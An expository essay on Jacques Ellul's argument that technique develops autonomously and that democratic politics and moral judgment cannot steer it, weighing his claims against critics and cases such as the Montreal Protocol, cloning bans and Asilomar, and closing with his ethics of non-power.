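# Jacques Ellul's claim that ethics and politics cannot steer technique

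## What Ellul meant by technique and by its autonomy

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist, historian of institutions and lay theologian. He argued that modern societies no longer govern the methods by which they work, organize and fight, and that neither moral judgment nor democratic politics determines how those methods develop. He called these methods "technique" and their development "autonomous", using both words in his own senses. His main statement of the argument, *The Technological Society* (1954), drew little notice in France and gained a readership after an English translation appeared in 1964.

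Ellul grew up in a poor family in Bordeaux and read Marx as a student there in 1930. The Vichy government dismissed him from a university post in 1940. He farmed, worked with the Resistance, and briefly tried politics after the Liberation before settling into a long career at the University of Bordeaux. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book of interviews recorded for Canadian radio, Ellul recalled asking himself what Marx would have picked out as the decisive fact had he lived in the twentieth century. His answer was technique, because Soviet and American factories seemed to him the same.

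*The Technological Society* gives Ellul's general account of technique. *The Political Illusion* (1965), which he traced in part to his own time among politicians, deals with what citizens and governments can do, and *The Technological System* (1977) returns to technique in the age of the computer. *Confronting the Technological Society*, an anniversary essay in The New Atlantis, explains that Ellul meant to pair each sociological study with a contrasting biblical or theological one. He complained in 1981 that nobody read them together. Readers who know only the sociological books find a diagnosis but no remedy. Ellul says he deliberately left one out because he could see no solution in the existing facts.

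### Technique, machines and applied science

Ellul defines technique as all the methods, in "every field" of human life, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency" at a given stage of development. Willem Vanderburg, an engineer who spent about five years working with Ellul, explains efficiency in an appendix to *Perspectives on Our Age* as the ratio of desired outputs to required inputs, taken without regard to their meaning for human life. A method's efficiency is "absolute" if nothing else available at the time does better. The more important part of the definition is "every field", which includes office routine, economic planning, propaganda, surgery and teaching as well as engineering.

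Ellul accepts that people have always had methods. A swordsmith who makes a good blade by habit and feel performs what he calls a technical operation. An analyst who tabulates the performance of such blades and picks the best, by contrast, is comparing means deliberately. After seeing what comparison yields, the analyst will try it on matters that people used to leave to custom or chance. Ellul thinks this way of thinking, spread across a whole society, separates modern technique from everything before it.

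Machines came first, and Ellul still considers them the purest example of technique, but they are now a small part of it. An economic plan, for example, is a technique that involves no physical motion. Administrators and planners did much to fit the factory into nineteenth-century society by clearing old housing and building the towns that industry needed. The historian Arnold Toynbee believed that an age of organization was succeeding the technical age and might correct its faults. Ellul replied that organization is itself technique, applied to social and administrative life, so it treats the old problems with the methods that produced them.

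He also rejects the view that technique is simply applied science. Inventors built and improved the steam engine by trial and error long before anyone could explain it scientifically. According to Ellul, Michael Faraday could not work out precise theories about the constitution of matter because nobody could yet produce a good enough vacuum. Science and technique now depend on each other, and Ellul mentions an atomic scientist who stayed in a government laboratory because it had the only microscope of its kind.

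### The one best way

Automatism is Ellul's name for the process by which calculation displaces choice once methods can be measured. Suppose a factory manager has two ways of making a part. If custom, the workers' comfort and the look of the product all count, the manager has to weigh unlike things against each other, and two sensible managers may decide differently. If everyone accepts output per hour as the test, engineers can measure both methods, and the decision becomes, in Ellul's comparison, as impersonal as the fact that 4 is greater than 3. The manager still signs the order, but Ellul does not call this a choice, because a machine could have reached the same result.

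Competition spreads technique beyond the factory. In Ellul's view, Lenin turned politics from an art that depended on personal gifts into a method that even a mediocre politician could apply, and opponents without a comparable method needed far more resources to keep up. Anyone who faces such a rival can either keep to older means and lose, or win by adopting the efficient ones and lose the freedom to do things differently.

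Some of Ellul's own examples weaken his argument. Industrialists first concentrated their plants and later began to disperse them, and some producers gave up higher output per worker for steadier output. Ellul counts these changes as improvements in method, but in each case someone had changed the measure of efficiency, and calculations using the old measure could not have justified that choice. He also reports that firms bought patents to shelve new machines, and that in 1933 machines already running at England's largest glass factory were bought up and destroyed. He thought this showed that capitalism was obstructing automatism and that automatism would crush capitalism, which has not happened. His argument is strongest where people already agree on what to measure and where rivals can punish anyone who ignores the result.

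### Self-augmentation

Ellul also holds that technique grows without anyone planning it. Thousands of workers, teachers and engineers make small improvements in their own fields, and these accumulate until a larger advance needs only a competent person to combine them. He takes simultaneous invention as evidence, writing that by 1939 atomic research in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached almost the same point.

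Each advance then opens the way to others. The internal-combustion engine made the car and the submarine possible. Military planners devised operational research, the mathematical study of decisions, and administrators soon found that it suited decisions of any kind. Advances also create problems that require further advances. Ellul's example is the kitchen waste-disposal unit, which saves the household some work but pollutes the rivers. Engineers must then find a way to purify the water, and purifying it takes more oxygen. *Technique and Control*, a recent introduction to his sociology, adds the example of American reliance on cars, which led to sprawl and congestion and then to more roads.

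Ellul condenses this into two laws: technical progress within a civilization is irreversible, and it tends to follow a geometric progression. The argument for the second law is that techniques combine, so the number of possible combinations rises faster than the number of techniques. Ten techniques allow 45 pairings, and twenty allow 190. Pairings alone do not make a geometric progression, though, and Ellul does not measure one. The closest he comes is his claim that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. He applies both laws to technique as a whole and accepts that any single technique may stall.

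Ellul plays down money. *The Technological Society* argues that the preceding technical situation alone determines the next step, while *Technique and Control* argues that capital still drives much of the process. The waste-disposal example fits either reading, because the polluted river is a technical problem, but someone has to decide that clean water is worth paying for.

### Good uses, bad uses and the bomb

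Ellul rejects the common view that technique is neutral and that everything depends on how we use it. He defines a technique as itself a way of using something, with its own rules. By this definition, a driver who deliberately runs down a neighbor has committed a crime but has not discovered a second technical use for the car. The argument settles little, because defining technique as the efficient use of a thing rules out bad uses in advance.

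His better argument is that a technique's harmful effects come with its useful ones. A police force that wants to be certain of catching criminals has to know about everyone, since it cannot tell beforehand who will offend. Ellul cites the "suspect files" that the head of the Paris police described in 1951, which covered people who had never had a legal case against them. In Brazil, planters cleared forest to grow sugar cane, and erosion then carried off the topsoil. Any agronomist of a century earlier would have called the clearing an advance. Nobody in these cases set out to misuse anything, and resolving to use technique only for good would not have prevented the harm.

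Atomic energy is the example Ellul works out most fully. He argues that physicists could not have developed nuclear power without the bomb, because the bomb is by far the simplest application of atomic energy, and engineers who want industrial power must solve all the problems of the bomb and more. He cites a lecture that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, gave in Paris in 1958. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) repeats the example and also relies on Oppenheimer.

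The history does not support the engineering claim. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in a reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test in July 1945, which used plutonium made in reactors. A power reactor can run on natural uranium and does not need the machinery that detonates a weapon. The history better supports Ellul on money and institutions. War budgets paid for much of the plant and expertise that civil nuclear power later used, and Britain's Calder Hall power station, which opened in 1956, also made plutonium for weapons.

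That is a different kind of dependence, however, and it operates through the state. Ellul concedes this when he calls state action the deciding factor in atomic research. He falls back on the claim that all atomic research, including peaceful work, would have stopped without military funding. This is hard to reconcile with his own report of how far five countries had got by 1939. He also asserts that people necessarily use whatever technique makes available, quoting the French politician Jacques Soustelle on the bomb: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." But states have tested hydrogen bombs many times and have never used one in war.

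### How autonomous technique is

In the 1954 book, Ellul states autonomy in its most sweeping form. He writes that technique is the prime mover of social, political and economic change, and that it "tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitation." Even there he makes an exception for the laws of nature. Industrial bakers found that living dough did not suit their machines, so they altered the bread, and their success depended on people's tastes changing.

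In the 1970s Ellul protested that he had never said, as some readers thought, that nothing outside technique can affect it. He compared its autonomy to national sovereignty. A sovereign state cannot do whatever it pleases, because it exists among other states, but it still differs from a colony or a country whose government an invader has imposed. Similarly, a political decision can halt a line of technical work, and an economic crisis can deprive it of funds. Ellul grants that research has become expensive enough to depend on investors, and that technique and the economy influence each other, but he denies that politics or economics determines the development. The reasons for the next step come from existing methods and the problems they have raised, while outside forces can supply or withhold the means to take it.

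Ellul adds that a government that defies a technical requirement will eventually lose. In one of his examples, Peru asked the Soviet Union in 1968 for help with copper deposits that were hard to mine. The Soviet experts recommended the Americans, because only they had the equipment and skill. As Ellul says, technical capacity mattered more than ideology in this case, but Peru could still have chosen not to mine the copper.

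The qualified claim is more plausible than the sweeping one, but in making it Ellul concedes more than he seems to notice. He remarks that most of the electronic weapons used in Vietnam relied on processes known for a long time, and that the Nixon administration's preference for automation made them prominent. He says governments choose from an arsenal that they cannot use all at once. If so, political choice shapes which techniques mature, and therefore which problems the next generation of engineers will face. The prediction of eventual defeat is also difficult to test, because a defender can always say that the defeat has yet to come.

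### Two standing objections

Critics have long complained that Ellul treats technique, an abstraction, as an agent. At a 1962 conference that discussed his ideas, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong said that Ellul made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". The New Atlantis also reports that in 1984 the philosopher Albert Borgmann accused Ellul of explaining everything by technique while leaving technique itself obscure. Ellul invites such criticism by writing of technique as a blind force that reigns alone.

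Heystee answers that technique exists only when people practice it or machines carry it out. He therefore tries to rewrite Ellul's sentences with people as their subjects. "Technique selects the means" would become something like "Engineers and managers, whose superiors judge them by measured results, adopt the method that scores best, and those who refuse lose their posts or their customers." Anyone can check the conditions of the restated claim, such as whether rivals exist and whether they use the same measure. Heystee admits that he cannot write this way throughout, least of all when he reaches autonomy. This is a weakness because autonomy is the part of the theory that most needs a mechanism. Ellul would not have accepted a complete translation, because he believed in a collective social reality that is more than the sum of individual actions, though he acknowledged that other sociologists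 disagreed.

The historian Christopher Lasch charged Ellul with determinism in 1970, but Ellul had already replied to that charge in his foreword to the American edition. He wrote that he was describing a probable course and that events could prove him wrong. A general war might destroy technical society, God might intervene, or enough people might recognize the threat to their freedom and change direction. He denied that people had been free in the past, and defined freedom as the act of overcoming necessity, which starts with seeing it. He is much less guarded in the body of the book, where he says that no power on earth can withstand the pressures of technique. According to The New Atlantis, the book's most severe weakness is perhaps the difficulty of telling extrapolation from observation, and the foreword does not remove that difficulty.

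Vanderburg, in a 2004 preface to *Perspectives on Our Age*, states the qualified view more carefully than Ellul usually did. People and technique shape each other, and technique has "a measure of autonomy" where it shapes people more than they shape it. He compares the critic to a thermostat, which is not hostile to the heating when it signals that a room is too hot or too cold, and without which nobody could regulate the heating. Vanderburg adds that the critic's values must not themselves be products of technique. Unlike a thermostat, however, a critic has no direct connection to the system that needs regulating. Ellul made much the same point in the 1970s. He wrote that the technical system takes in information about its own workings but not about its effects on human life and nature, and that only people could make the missing connection.

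## Why Ellul held that democratic politics and the state cannot direct technique

Ellul thought governments would fail to direct technique, even though they can collect evidence of harm and pass laws in response. In his account, modern states grew out of the same process they would have to correct, and their officials can hardly act on a whole society without using technical methods.

### How the state becomes technical

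In *The Technological Society*, Ellul begins with the English textile industry. The flying shuttle of 1733 made weavers need more yarn than spinners could supply. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright built a power loom to absorb it. Factories that grouped many machines together needed production plans, capital, transport and large numbers of buyers. Workers crowded into cities, and the cities needed planners and, later, mass entertainment. Ellul says that someone then had to coordinate these methods and make people comply with them, and only a state could do so. The state needed efficient administrative, police and military techniques. It also needed propaganda and education, since force alone does not make people work willingly.

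This argument relies on need, but needs can go unmet. Ellul remarks, for example, that adequate transport came fifty years too late. His French evidence also counts against the argument. He says that Napoleon created the French administration in 1800 and that it stayed much the same until about 1940, so France had an effective central state before it had much mass production. War and taxation had already given rulers reasons to build one. Ellul's sequence helps explain why industrial states took on so many new tasks, but not where their power first came from.

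Ellul is more convincing about what happened as states moved into insurance, banking, industry and research. Officials copied the methods of large private firms because those methods worked better. In an extract in The Ellul Forum's *The Politics of Jacques Ellul* (2006), he writes that the people who run the nation then see it as an enterprise that ought to yield as much as possible, rather than as the expression of a popular will. States had previously restrained private technique by controlling explosives, breaking up trusts and limiting the abuse of workers. Ellul argues that once the state owns a technique, nobody is left to restrain it. He cites Britain, which forbade the traffic in narcotics but made wide use of it in India and China. The argument fits secret police forces and weapons programs well, but it is weaker where courts, opposition parties and independent inspectors can check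 a public body, because a state is not a single actor.

### Citizens, experts and officials

*The Technological System* adds five claims about politics, the first being that the better informed citizens are, the less they can take part. In April 1975 a scientist named Lattès argued in *Le Monde* that democracy requires well-informed citizens, and he listed seven questions people would have to answer before holding a valid opinion on energy. Ellul replied that energy is only one of dozens of such issues, along with inflation, military policy, multinational companies and aid to poor countries. Citizens would need a complete and honest file on each, and nobody has time to read them all. More reading would not help, because the leading scientists contradict one another. Ellul concluded that politicians are no better placed than citizens.

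Disagreement among experts also counts against Ellul's argument, however, because if they cannot agree on the best method, calculation has not settled the matter and somebody has to decide on other grounds. People can also decide which risks to accept without mastering all seven questions. In November 1978 Austrians voted, by a margin of less than one percentage point, not to start a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Ellul could point out that Austria then built a coal-fired station to replace it. Still, the voters refused a technique that their engineers had ready for use.

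Ellul next turns to the many writers, including the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who wanted the state to control technique. He complains that they imagine an all-powerful state that never abuses its power, and never say who will staff it. "Saints and martyrs?" he asks. He argues that real states consist of people who want power and of offices that are themselves increasingly technical, so giving them more authority would make technical society more orderly and more oppressive. This is a good objection to anyone who treats "the state" as a solution in itself. But it does not show that ordinary states are unable to restrain anything, and Ellul's own examples of antitrust and labor laws show that states have imposed some restraints.

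The third claim is that technicians originate political decisions. Ellul uses "technician" for anyone whose work is to find or apply the most efficient method, so the word covers economists, planners and administrators as well as engineers. In his account, they prepare the options before a minister sees them, and usually only one looks reasonable. The minister may reject it but will take the blame if the alternative fails. Public opinion tends to side with the technicians. Ellul says that the French at first approved of their government closing the frontier with Franco's Spain, but that about six months of warnings about lost trade turned them against it. He also repeats, with reservations, a story that a government computer made the decision to recall General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War. In fact, President Truman dismissed MacArthur for a political reason: the general had publicly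 opposed his policy.

Ellul adds that states seek power and therefore choose the techniques that increase it. In Japan, for example, the trade ministry backed computing, nuclear energy and space programs and took no interest in small-scale techniques. States do tend to choose this way, but Ellul overstates the point when he says they can't choose otherwise. South Africa, for instance, built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them around 1990.

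Ellul's last claim is that when politicians do intervene for purely political reasons, the result is generally disastrous. In one of his examples, again from Japan, a research group had built a rocket and satellite without foreign help. The government then gave the space program to a new agency, which brought in large firms and, through them, American influence. Ellul calls the intervention incoherent and obstructive. The agency did rely on American designs for years, but in 1994 it launched the H-II, a large rocket that Japanese engineers had developed themselves. The intervention may have diverted the program for a time, but it was hardly a disaster. Ellul also lists political choices that went wrong without counting those that went well.

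### The political illusion

Ellul makes his broadest case in *The Political Illusion* (*L'illusion politique*, 1965). He argues that a decision is truly political only if politicians have several workable options and their choice shapes the future for some time. He thinks both conditions are disappearing. Serious matters, such as whether to build dams or drill for oil in the Sahara, depend on technical studies, and the resulting programs continue regardless of who is in office. Politicians are left with the events of the day, and their constant activity hides how little they decide. The illusion is the belief that citizens and politicians direct society through the state.

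Ellul's best example is the uranium-enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. Work began in 1955 on the advice of technicians, well before parliament considered it, and successive governments continued it. In 1962 politicians who had belonged to those governments attacked the plant as militarist. Ellul concedes that a debate was possible, but says that the public could not get the information and that politicians could not discuss the technical questions. The case is good evidence of secrecy and momentum but weaker evidence of necessity, because French leaders wanted nuclear weapons for national independence, and engineers could not calculate the value of independence.

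Ellul rejected the common reply that parliament can still choose the ends while experts choose the means. He argued that the main ends, among them rapid growth and aid to poorer countries, are already fixed, and that technicians determine what can be done and in what order. He was wrong at least about aid, since governments have repeatedly changed how much they give, and in 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency.

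The sociologist Michel Crozier raised a more difficult objection, that experts have power only while a field is uncertain, because once they have reduced their knowledge to rules, other people can apply the rules. Ellul replies that this is true of outside consultants, but that technicians whose methods prove reliable get permanent posts, as economic planners did in France, and take part in every later decision. He accepts that they make mistakes, such as the Soviet decision in 1954 to plow up poor land, but thinks that hardly anyone else can contest their findings. The growth of central banks and regulatory agencies with permanent expert staffs supports Ellul here, although legislatures gave these bodies their mandates and can change them.

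Ellul's six months on the Bordeaux city council, beginning in October 1944, influenced his view. The political scientist Patrick Troude-Chastenet writes in The Ellul Forum that Ellul came away convinced that committees, civil servants and experts controlled the elected members. He often skipped public meetings because he thought the important decisions had already been made elsewhere. Six months on one council at the end of a war is weak evidence for a general theory. Troude-Chastenet objects that Ellul sets so high a standard for democracy that he stops distinguishing imperfect democracies from totalitarian states. The distinction matters for controlling technique, since Soviet citizens could not have held a vote like the Austrian one.

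Ellul's claim is about conventional politics, conducted through parties and the state. He thought that ignoring politics would only strengthen the state, and he wanted associations that were financially and intellectually independent of it and could refuse even its gifts. In 1982 he wrote of technique, "I never said that it could not be mastered," and he hoped that small computers would help self-managed groups coordinate their work.

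### Why technicians do not rule

In *Perspectives on Our Age*, Ellul denies that the technicians who prepare political decisions also govern. He calls them a ruling class in the sense that they have knowledge that everyone else needs and does not understand. But he says they do not hold, in any society, the complete political power that an aristocracy or a monarch might have. He sees only a trend in that direction.

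In *The Technological Society*, Ellul argues that managers carry out orders and cannot openly defy their masters, who can do nothing without them. Technicians also disagree among themselves. Ellul discusses a writer on colonial Africa who contrasted administrators' plans for barracks and military roads with agronomists' plans for cotton. The writer saw this as a conflict between politicians and technicians, but Ellul points out that soldiers are technicians too.

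Ellul's theory has a gap where experts' priorities conflict. A soldier and an agronomist measure success differently, and neither measure can determine whether roads or cotton should come first. Ellul expected a "political technique" to combine all the others, but he admitted that it was still at a very early stage. Until such a technique exists, somebody has to choose between the experts, which is a political decision by Ellul's own definition.

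### Habermas, Winner and Feenberg

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also worried that governments were turning questions about how to live into technical ones, but he thought that public discussion could reverse this. In essays of the 1960s he described several ways of dividing the work between experts and politicians, including one in which politicians choose the ends and leave the means to experts, and another in which the experts' findings leave politicians with nothing to decide. Habermas preferred a third, in which experts and politicians correct each other in a debate that the public can join. He argued that citizens would have something to control because public investment steers much of technical progress.

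Ellul dismissed Habermas's proposal as a pious hope. Habermas had asked whether "one" should leave knowledge to technical specialists or let citizens take possession of it through discussion, and Ellul asked who this "one" was. The question is fair, and Habermas did not identify a group with both the power and the motive to make the change. But Habermas thought that most people's withdrawal from politics stood in the way, and he had not claimed that the right kind of public existed. Ellul borrows this diagnosis elsewhere in *The Technological System*. They disagree mainly about whether better institutions could help, and Ellul's attack offers little evidence on that point.

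The American political theorist Langdon Winner kept much of Ellul's argument but gave it a clearer mechanism. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they already have. A large organization may influence the agency that regulates it, look for a new mission when the old one ends, promote the needs it serves, or find a crisis that justifies its expansion. Researchers can check for each of these in budgets and lobbying records. On Winner's account, political control fails to the extent that such organizations have captured it, which varies from case to case. He also compared technical systems to legislation, since both settle how people will live for a long time, and argued that citizens should debate such systems beforehand. He returned to Ellul's *The Political Illusion* in his 2016 talk *Radical Upheavals in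 the Sixties and Since*.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg goes further and disputes that efficiency is a fixed measure. In *Questioning Technology* (1999) he discusses American steamboats, whose boilers often exploded in the early nineteenth century. Owners resisted safer designs because of the cost. Congress imposed effective standards in 1852, accidents fell, and engineers came to treat safety as part of what a boiler is. Feenberg calls such built-in requirements a "technical code". He also describes Minitel, a network of home terminals that the French state introduced in the early 1980s to distribute information. Users turned it into a way to chat with strangers.

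In both of Feenberg's cases, legislators and users changed the standard by which engineers worked. If "directing" technique means deciding what counts as a good design, the cases show that outsiders can do it. But as Ellul could point out, people ended up with more technique in both cases, and neither shows that outsiders can stop technique as a whole from growing, which was his larger concern.

### Ozone and cloning

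The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of governments redirecting an industry worldwide. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed on the protocol in 1987. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and together they have phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

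A defender of Ellul would say that this worked only because chemists could supply substitutes, but political pressure helped bring those substitutes into existence. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when it no longer expected strict regulation. In 1986 it said that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Later events fit Ellul's claim better. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced many CFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 governments had to agree to limit those as well. Politicians chose the direction both times, but they were moving industry from one technique to another.

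Bans on human reproductive cloning are a different kind of case, because no other method produces a genetic copy of an existing person. Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998, Britain passed a ban in 2001, and dozens of other countries have also passed bans. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

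The limit on human cloning has held for almost thirty years, but there has been little pressure to break it. Most attempts at cloning animals fail, many of the clones that are born die young, and few people want to have children this way. A country that permits cloning gains no advantage over one that forbids it. The case is evidence against the idea that people will do whatever they are able to do, but it is weak evidence about techniques that make a state richer or stronger than its rivals, where Ellul's argument is strongest.

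### Whether the claim could be proved false

Ellul set no time limit on his prediction that governments lose in the end, so a restriction that survives cannot refute it. The ozone and cloning cases suggest two more replies to apparent counterexamples. A defender can say that technique solved the problem where a substitute exists, and that there was never a technical requirement where nobody pushes against a restriction. Together, these replies could explain away any case.

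Ellul sometimes makes a weaker claim. He denies being a fatalist and says only that independent political decisions are becoming rarer and that necessity prevails "most often" at present. That claim could be disproved, but testing it would require counting decisions, which he does not try to do.

Some of Ellul's narrower predictions have failed. In *The Technological Society* he wrote that there is a single optimum tax system and that all states were moving toward it. The United States is still the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without a value-added tax, and governments everywhere still disagree about how heavily to tax the rich. In *The Technological System* he wrote that once people have launched an operation they have to finish it, however disastrous, citing the supersonic airliner Concorde. Britain and France did finish Concorde, but in 1971, six years before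 the book appeared, the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner even though European and Soviet prototypes were already flying.

The American aircraft industry did not suffer from Congress's 1971 decision to stop funding a supersonic airliner, and only fourteen Concordes entered airline service. Ellul could answer that supersonic travel turned out to be inefficient, so Congress had not defied a real technical requirement. But few engineers in 1971 would have predicted that. To make the claim testable, a defender would have to name the requirement before the outcome is known and say how long a government could resist it and what harm resisting would cause.

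## Why Ellul held that moral judgment fails, and the ethics of non-power he proposed

Ellul expected moral judgment to fail for reasons similar to those he gave for the failure of politics. His argument has three premises. First, technique grows out of what people can already do, and values do not guide it. Second, people who make moral judgments have no power over the people who build, and nobody can say who should impose better ends. Third, the judges have themselves grown up with technique, which brings its own morality of efficiency and adaptation. Ellul makes the argument briefly in *The Technological Society*, more fully in *The Technological System*, and again in a 1983 essay, "The Search for Ethics in a Technicist Society".

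### Objectives without ideals

The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* reprints passages from the 1983 essay in which Ellul separates three things that people call ends. An objective is a problem a researcher is working on, such as making a battery lighter. A goal is broader, such as a nation's wish to import less oil. An ideal is a value such as justice or freedom. Ellul says that science and technique develop according to objectives, occasionally in relation to goals, and never for ideals. This follows from his account of self-augmentation, in which the next task comes from existing methods and the problems they raise.

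"Never" is too strong. In the early 1950s the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger and the heiress Katharine McCormick wanted a contraceptive that women could control themselves. Drug companies were reluctant to fund the work, so McCormick paid for much of it, and American regulators approved the pill in 1960. Ellul could reply that chemists had to make the hormones first, but the hormones alone had not persuaded companies to look for a contraceptive, whereas McCormick acted on a conviction about women's freedom. Ellul's premise is more believable as a claim about the usual case. Most engineers start from a problem left by the last project, and few could name an ideal that solving it serves.

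### Who is to judge?

Ellul then argues that technicians regard morality as a private matter with no bearing on their work. He cites a March 1961 French education ministry survey of science students at the elite colleges and those preparing to enter them. Almost all denied that philosophy had any value. They also found literature uninteresting, but thought it useful to know French well enough to write reports. Ellul also rejects the common compromise of leaving research free and applying moral judgment only when the results are used. In his view, the people who apply research have the same habits as researchers and claim the same freedom, so a critic who accepts that research should be free from moral judgment has already conceded the same for its applications.

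In the 1983 essay, Ellul asks those who want to subordinate technique to moral ends which human beings will do it, much the same question he had put to Habermas. He thinks specialists are no better placed than politicians or citizens, since each specialist understands only a tiny part of technique. He also thinks people have often set up "Councils of the Wise" and international commissions only to demonstrate their own importance.

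One of Ellul's examples counts against his claim that ethics cannot steer technique. He reports that French courts refused to allow some medical experiments even when the subject consented, and that doctors complained that the law was impeding progress. He uses the complaint to show how technicians think, but the doctors were complaining because the courts could restrict their work. In the United States, a 1974 law required review boards for federally funded research on human subjects, and such boards can stop a study on ethical grounds.

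A 1975 meeting of biologists, which Ellul mentions, is a harder test because the builders judged themselves. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at MIT in April 1974. That July they published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to suspend such work until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975, with lawyers and other guests. The researcher Katja Grace writes that the main fear was new disease-causing organisms, with cancer-causing gut bacteria a prominent example. The participants ended the moratorium and designed safety guidelines that required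 stronger containment for riskier experiments.

Ellul asked who would act. At Asilomar the researchers did, and they had power over one another that no philosopher had. Outsiders soon gained some power over them too. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to study the matter. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed under somewhat stricter rules than the federal ones, and the council agreed. Ellul had asked sarcastically whether "just any passer-by" could master technique. The Cambridge residents did not master it, but they set conditions that two powerful universities had to meet.

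Yet much about Asilomar fits Ellul's account. The pause lasted about seven months. The organizers kept biological weapons and human genetic alteration off the agenda, so the meeting dealt with how to do the experiments safely and hardly touched on their purpose. Its solution was another technique, containment. Stanford applied for a patent on the method during the moratorium, and by the spring of 1976 investors had founded Genentech, the first major company to exploit it. The conditions for restraint were also unusually favorable, because the field was small and an escaped germ would have endangered the researchers first. When scientists returned for the fiftieth anniversary, they failed to produce a joint statement, as Bossu (2025) reports in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*. Asilomar shows that moral concern can interrupt technical work and change how people do it, contrary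 to Ellul's second premise, but it gives much less reason to think that moral concern can determine a field's direction.

### A morality of adaptation

Ellul's third premise would explain why the Asilomar scientists chose a technical answer. In the 1983 essay he describes a child who is born into a technical environment, learns to cross the street at the traffic lights, and goes to school to prepare for a technical job. Work, television, advertising and computer games continue the training. Ellul concludes that the people who are supposed to redirect technique have already adjusted to it, and so cannot redirect it with any independence. He adds that many people now treat adjustment as a duty. They regard technique as a fact, and old beliefs and feelings as obstacles that a sensible person should clear away.

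*Technological Morality vs. The Ethics of Freedom* (Marques-Rollison, 2024) traces this idea to *To Will and To Do* (1964), Ellul's introduction to Christian ethics. Ellul treated a morality as the rules by which a group justifies the way it already lives. He thought that Western morality in the 1960s consisted of a Christian remainder, concerned with individual virtue and charity, and a growing technical part, concerned with collective virtues and work. In the technical part, "normal" replaces "good", success proves that an action was right, and motives matter little as long as behavior conforms. *The Technological System* lists its virtues, such as precision, seriousness, cooperation and above all hard work. Ellul thought this morality had an advantage over its rivals because things obviously stop working when people break its rules.

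Ellul's favorite source is the biologist Jacques Monod. In a 1967 lecture at the Collège de France, Monod said that modern people are anxious because they cling to values that science has already destroyed, and that they should adopt an "ethics of knowledge" instead. Ellul took this as an open admission that science and technique now produce their own morality. But Monod made objective knowledge the highest good, not efficiency, and said that his ethics would teach contempt for violence and domination. To use Monod as support, Ellul had to insist that science has no real purpose except application, and one lecture is weak support for so broad a claim.

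The third premise also proves too much, because Ellul had a technical upbringing like everyone else. If such an upbringing rules out independent judgment, his own criticism is a product of technique. If it only makes independent judgment rare and difficult, then other people can judge too, and the premise no longer shows that moral judgment must fail. Ellul saw this problem and believed that people needed a point of support outside the technical system. As a Christian, he thought they had one.

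### Non-power

Ellul had wanted to publish that answer together with his diagnosis of technique. Marques-Rollison quotes a late letter in which Ellul recalls that the manuscript of *The Technological Society* ran to more than a thousand pages and paired each chapter on technique with one on theology or ethics. The publisher took only the sociology. The rest went into *The Ethics of Freedom*, and non-power belongs to this theological and ethical side of his work.

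The philosopher and Reformed pastor Frédéric Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, defines power as the capacity to do something, powerlessness as the lack of that capacity, and non-power as having it but choosing not to use it. Someone who cannot afford a car is powerless in that respect, while someone who owns one and leaves it in the garage may be practicing non-power. Ellul wants people to choose not to do everything they can, "even in the interest of defending one's own life".

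Ellul's model is Jesus, whom he regards as God and therefore as able to do anything. In the Gospels, Jesus asks John to baptize him, tells the Pharisees who want a miracle that they will get no sign except that of the prophet Jonah, does not call on the angels when soldiers arrest him, and does not come down from the cross. But he also heals the sick. In *Frente a crise ecológica, o desafio do não-poder* (2025), Rognon concludes from these stories that Jesus used his power out of love but refused to use it for display. Non-power therefore does not rule out every use of power, and a doctor who treats a patient does not violate it.

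Ellul wanted people to defy Gabor's law, the saying that whatever can be done technically will be done. Dennis Gabor, who won the 1971 Nobel Prize for inventing holography, was himself criticizing the habit of doing whatever is possible. Rognon notes that Ellul also words the law as a command, that everything possible *must* be done. Non-power is mainly a refusal of this command. The prediction is false if people leave even one feasible thing undone, and nobody is known to have cloned a child. But such exceptions don't refute the command, because people who believe it will treat each one as a failure that should be corrected.

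Non-violence is part of non-power, but in *Theology and Technique* Ellul complains that its advocates cite Gandhi to prove that it works. He argues that they have then accepted efficiency as the test, and that a violent wing will take over the movement when non-violence stops working. He wanted people to be able to say that an action is not efficient but is "good, just and true". Ellul allowed that someone committed to non-power might still commit an accidental act of violence, but he did not allow for violence as a strategy. Ted Kaczynski, who admired *The Technological Society*, used violence in this way and killed three people with bombs. Marques-Rollison thinks that almost any of Ellul's theological books would have challenged Kaczynski's justification for violence.

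### Freedom, conflict and transgression

The 1983 essay joins non-power to three other ideas, including freedom. Rognon describes this freedom as a continuing liberation from oneself, and especially from the hold of technical thinking on the imagination. Ellul does not mean the absence of obstacles. A free person still uses technique but treats it as a mere means. Ellul believed this freedom comes from God, who is outside the technical system while human beings are immersed in it. Christianity Today's *Activist and Ethicist, Meet Jacques Ellul* explains that he matched freedom with hope. In his view, hope begins when there is no human reason to expect improvement, so it is different from optimism.

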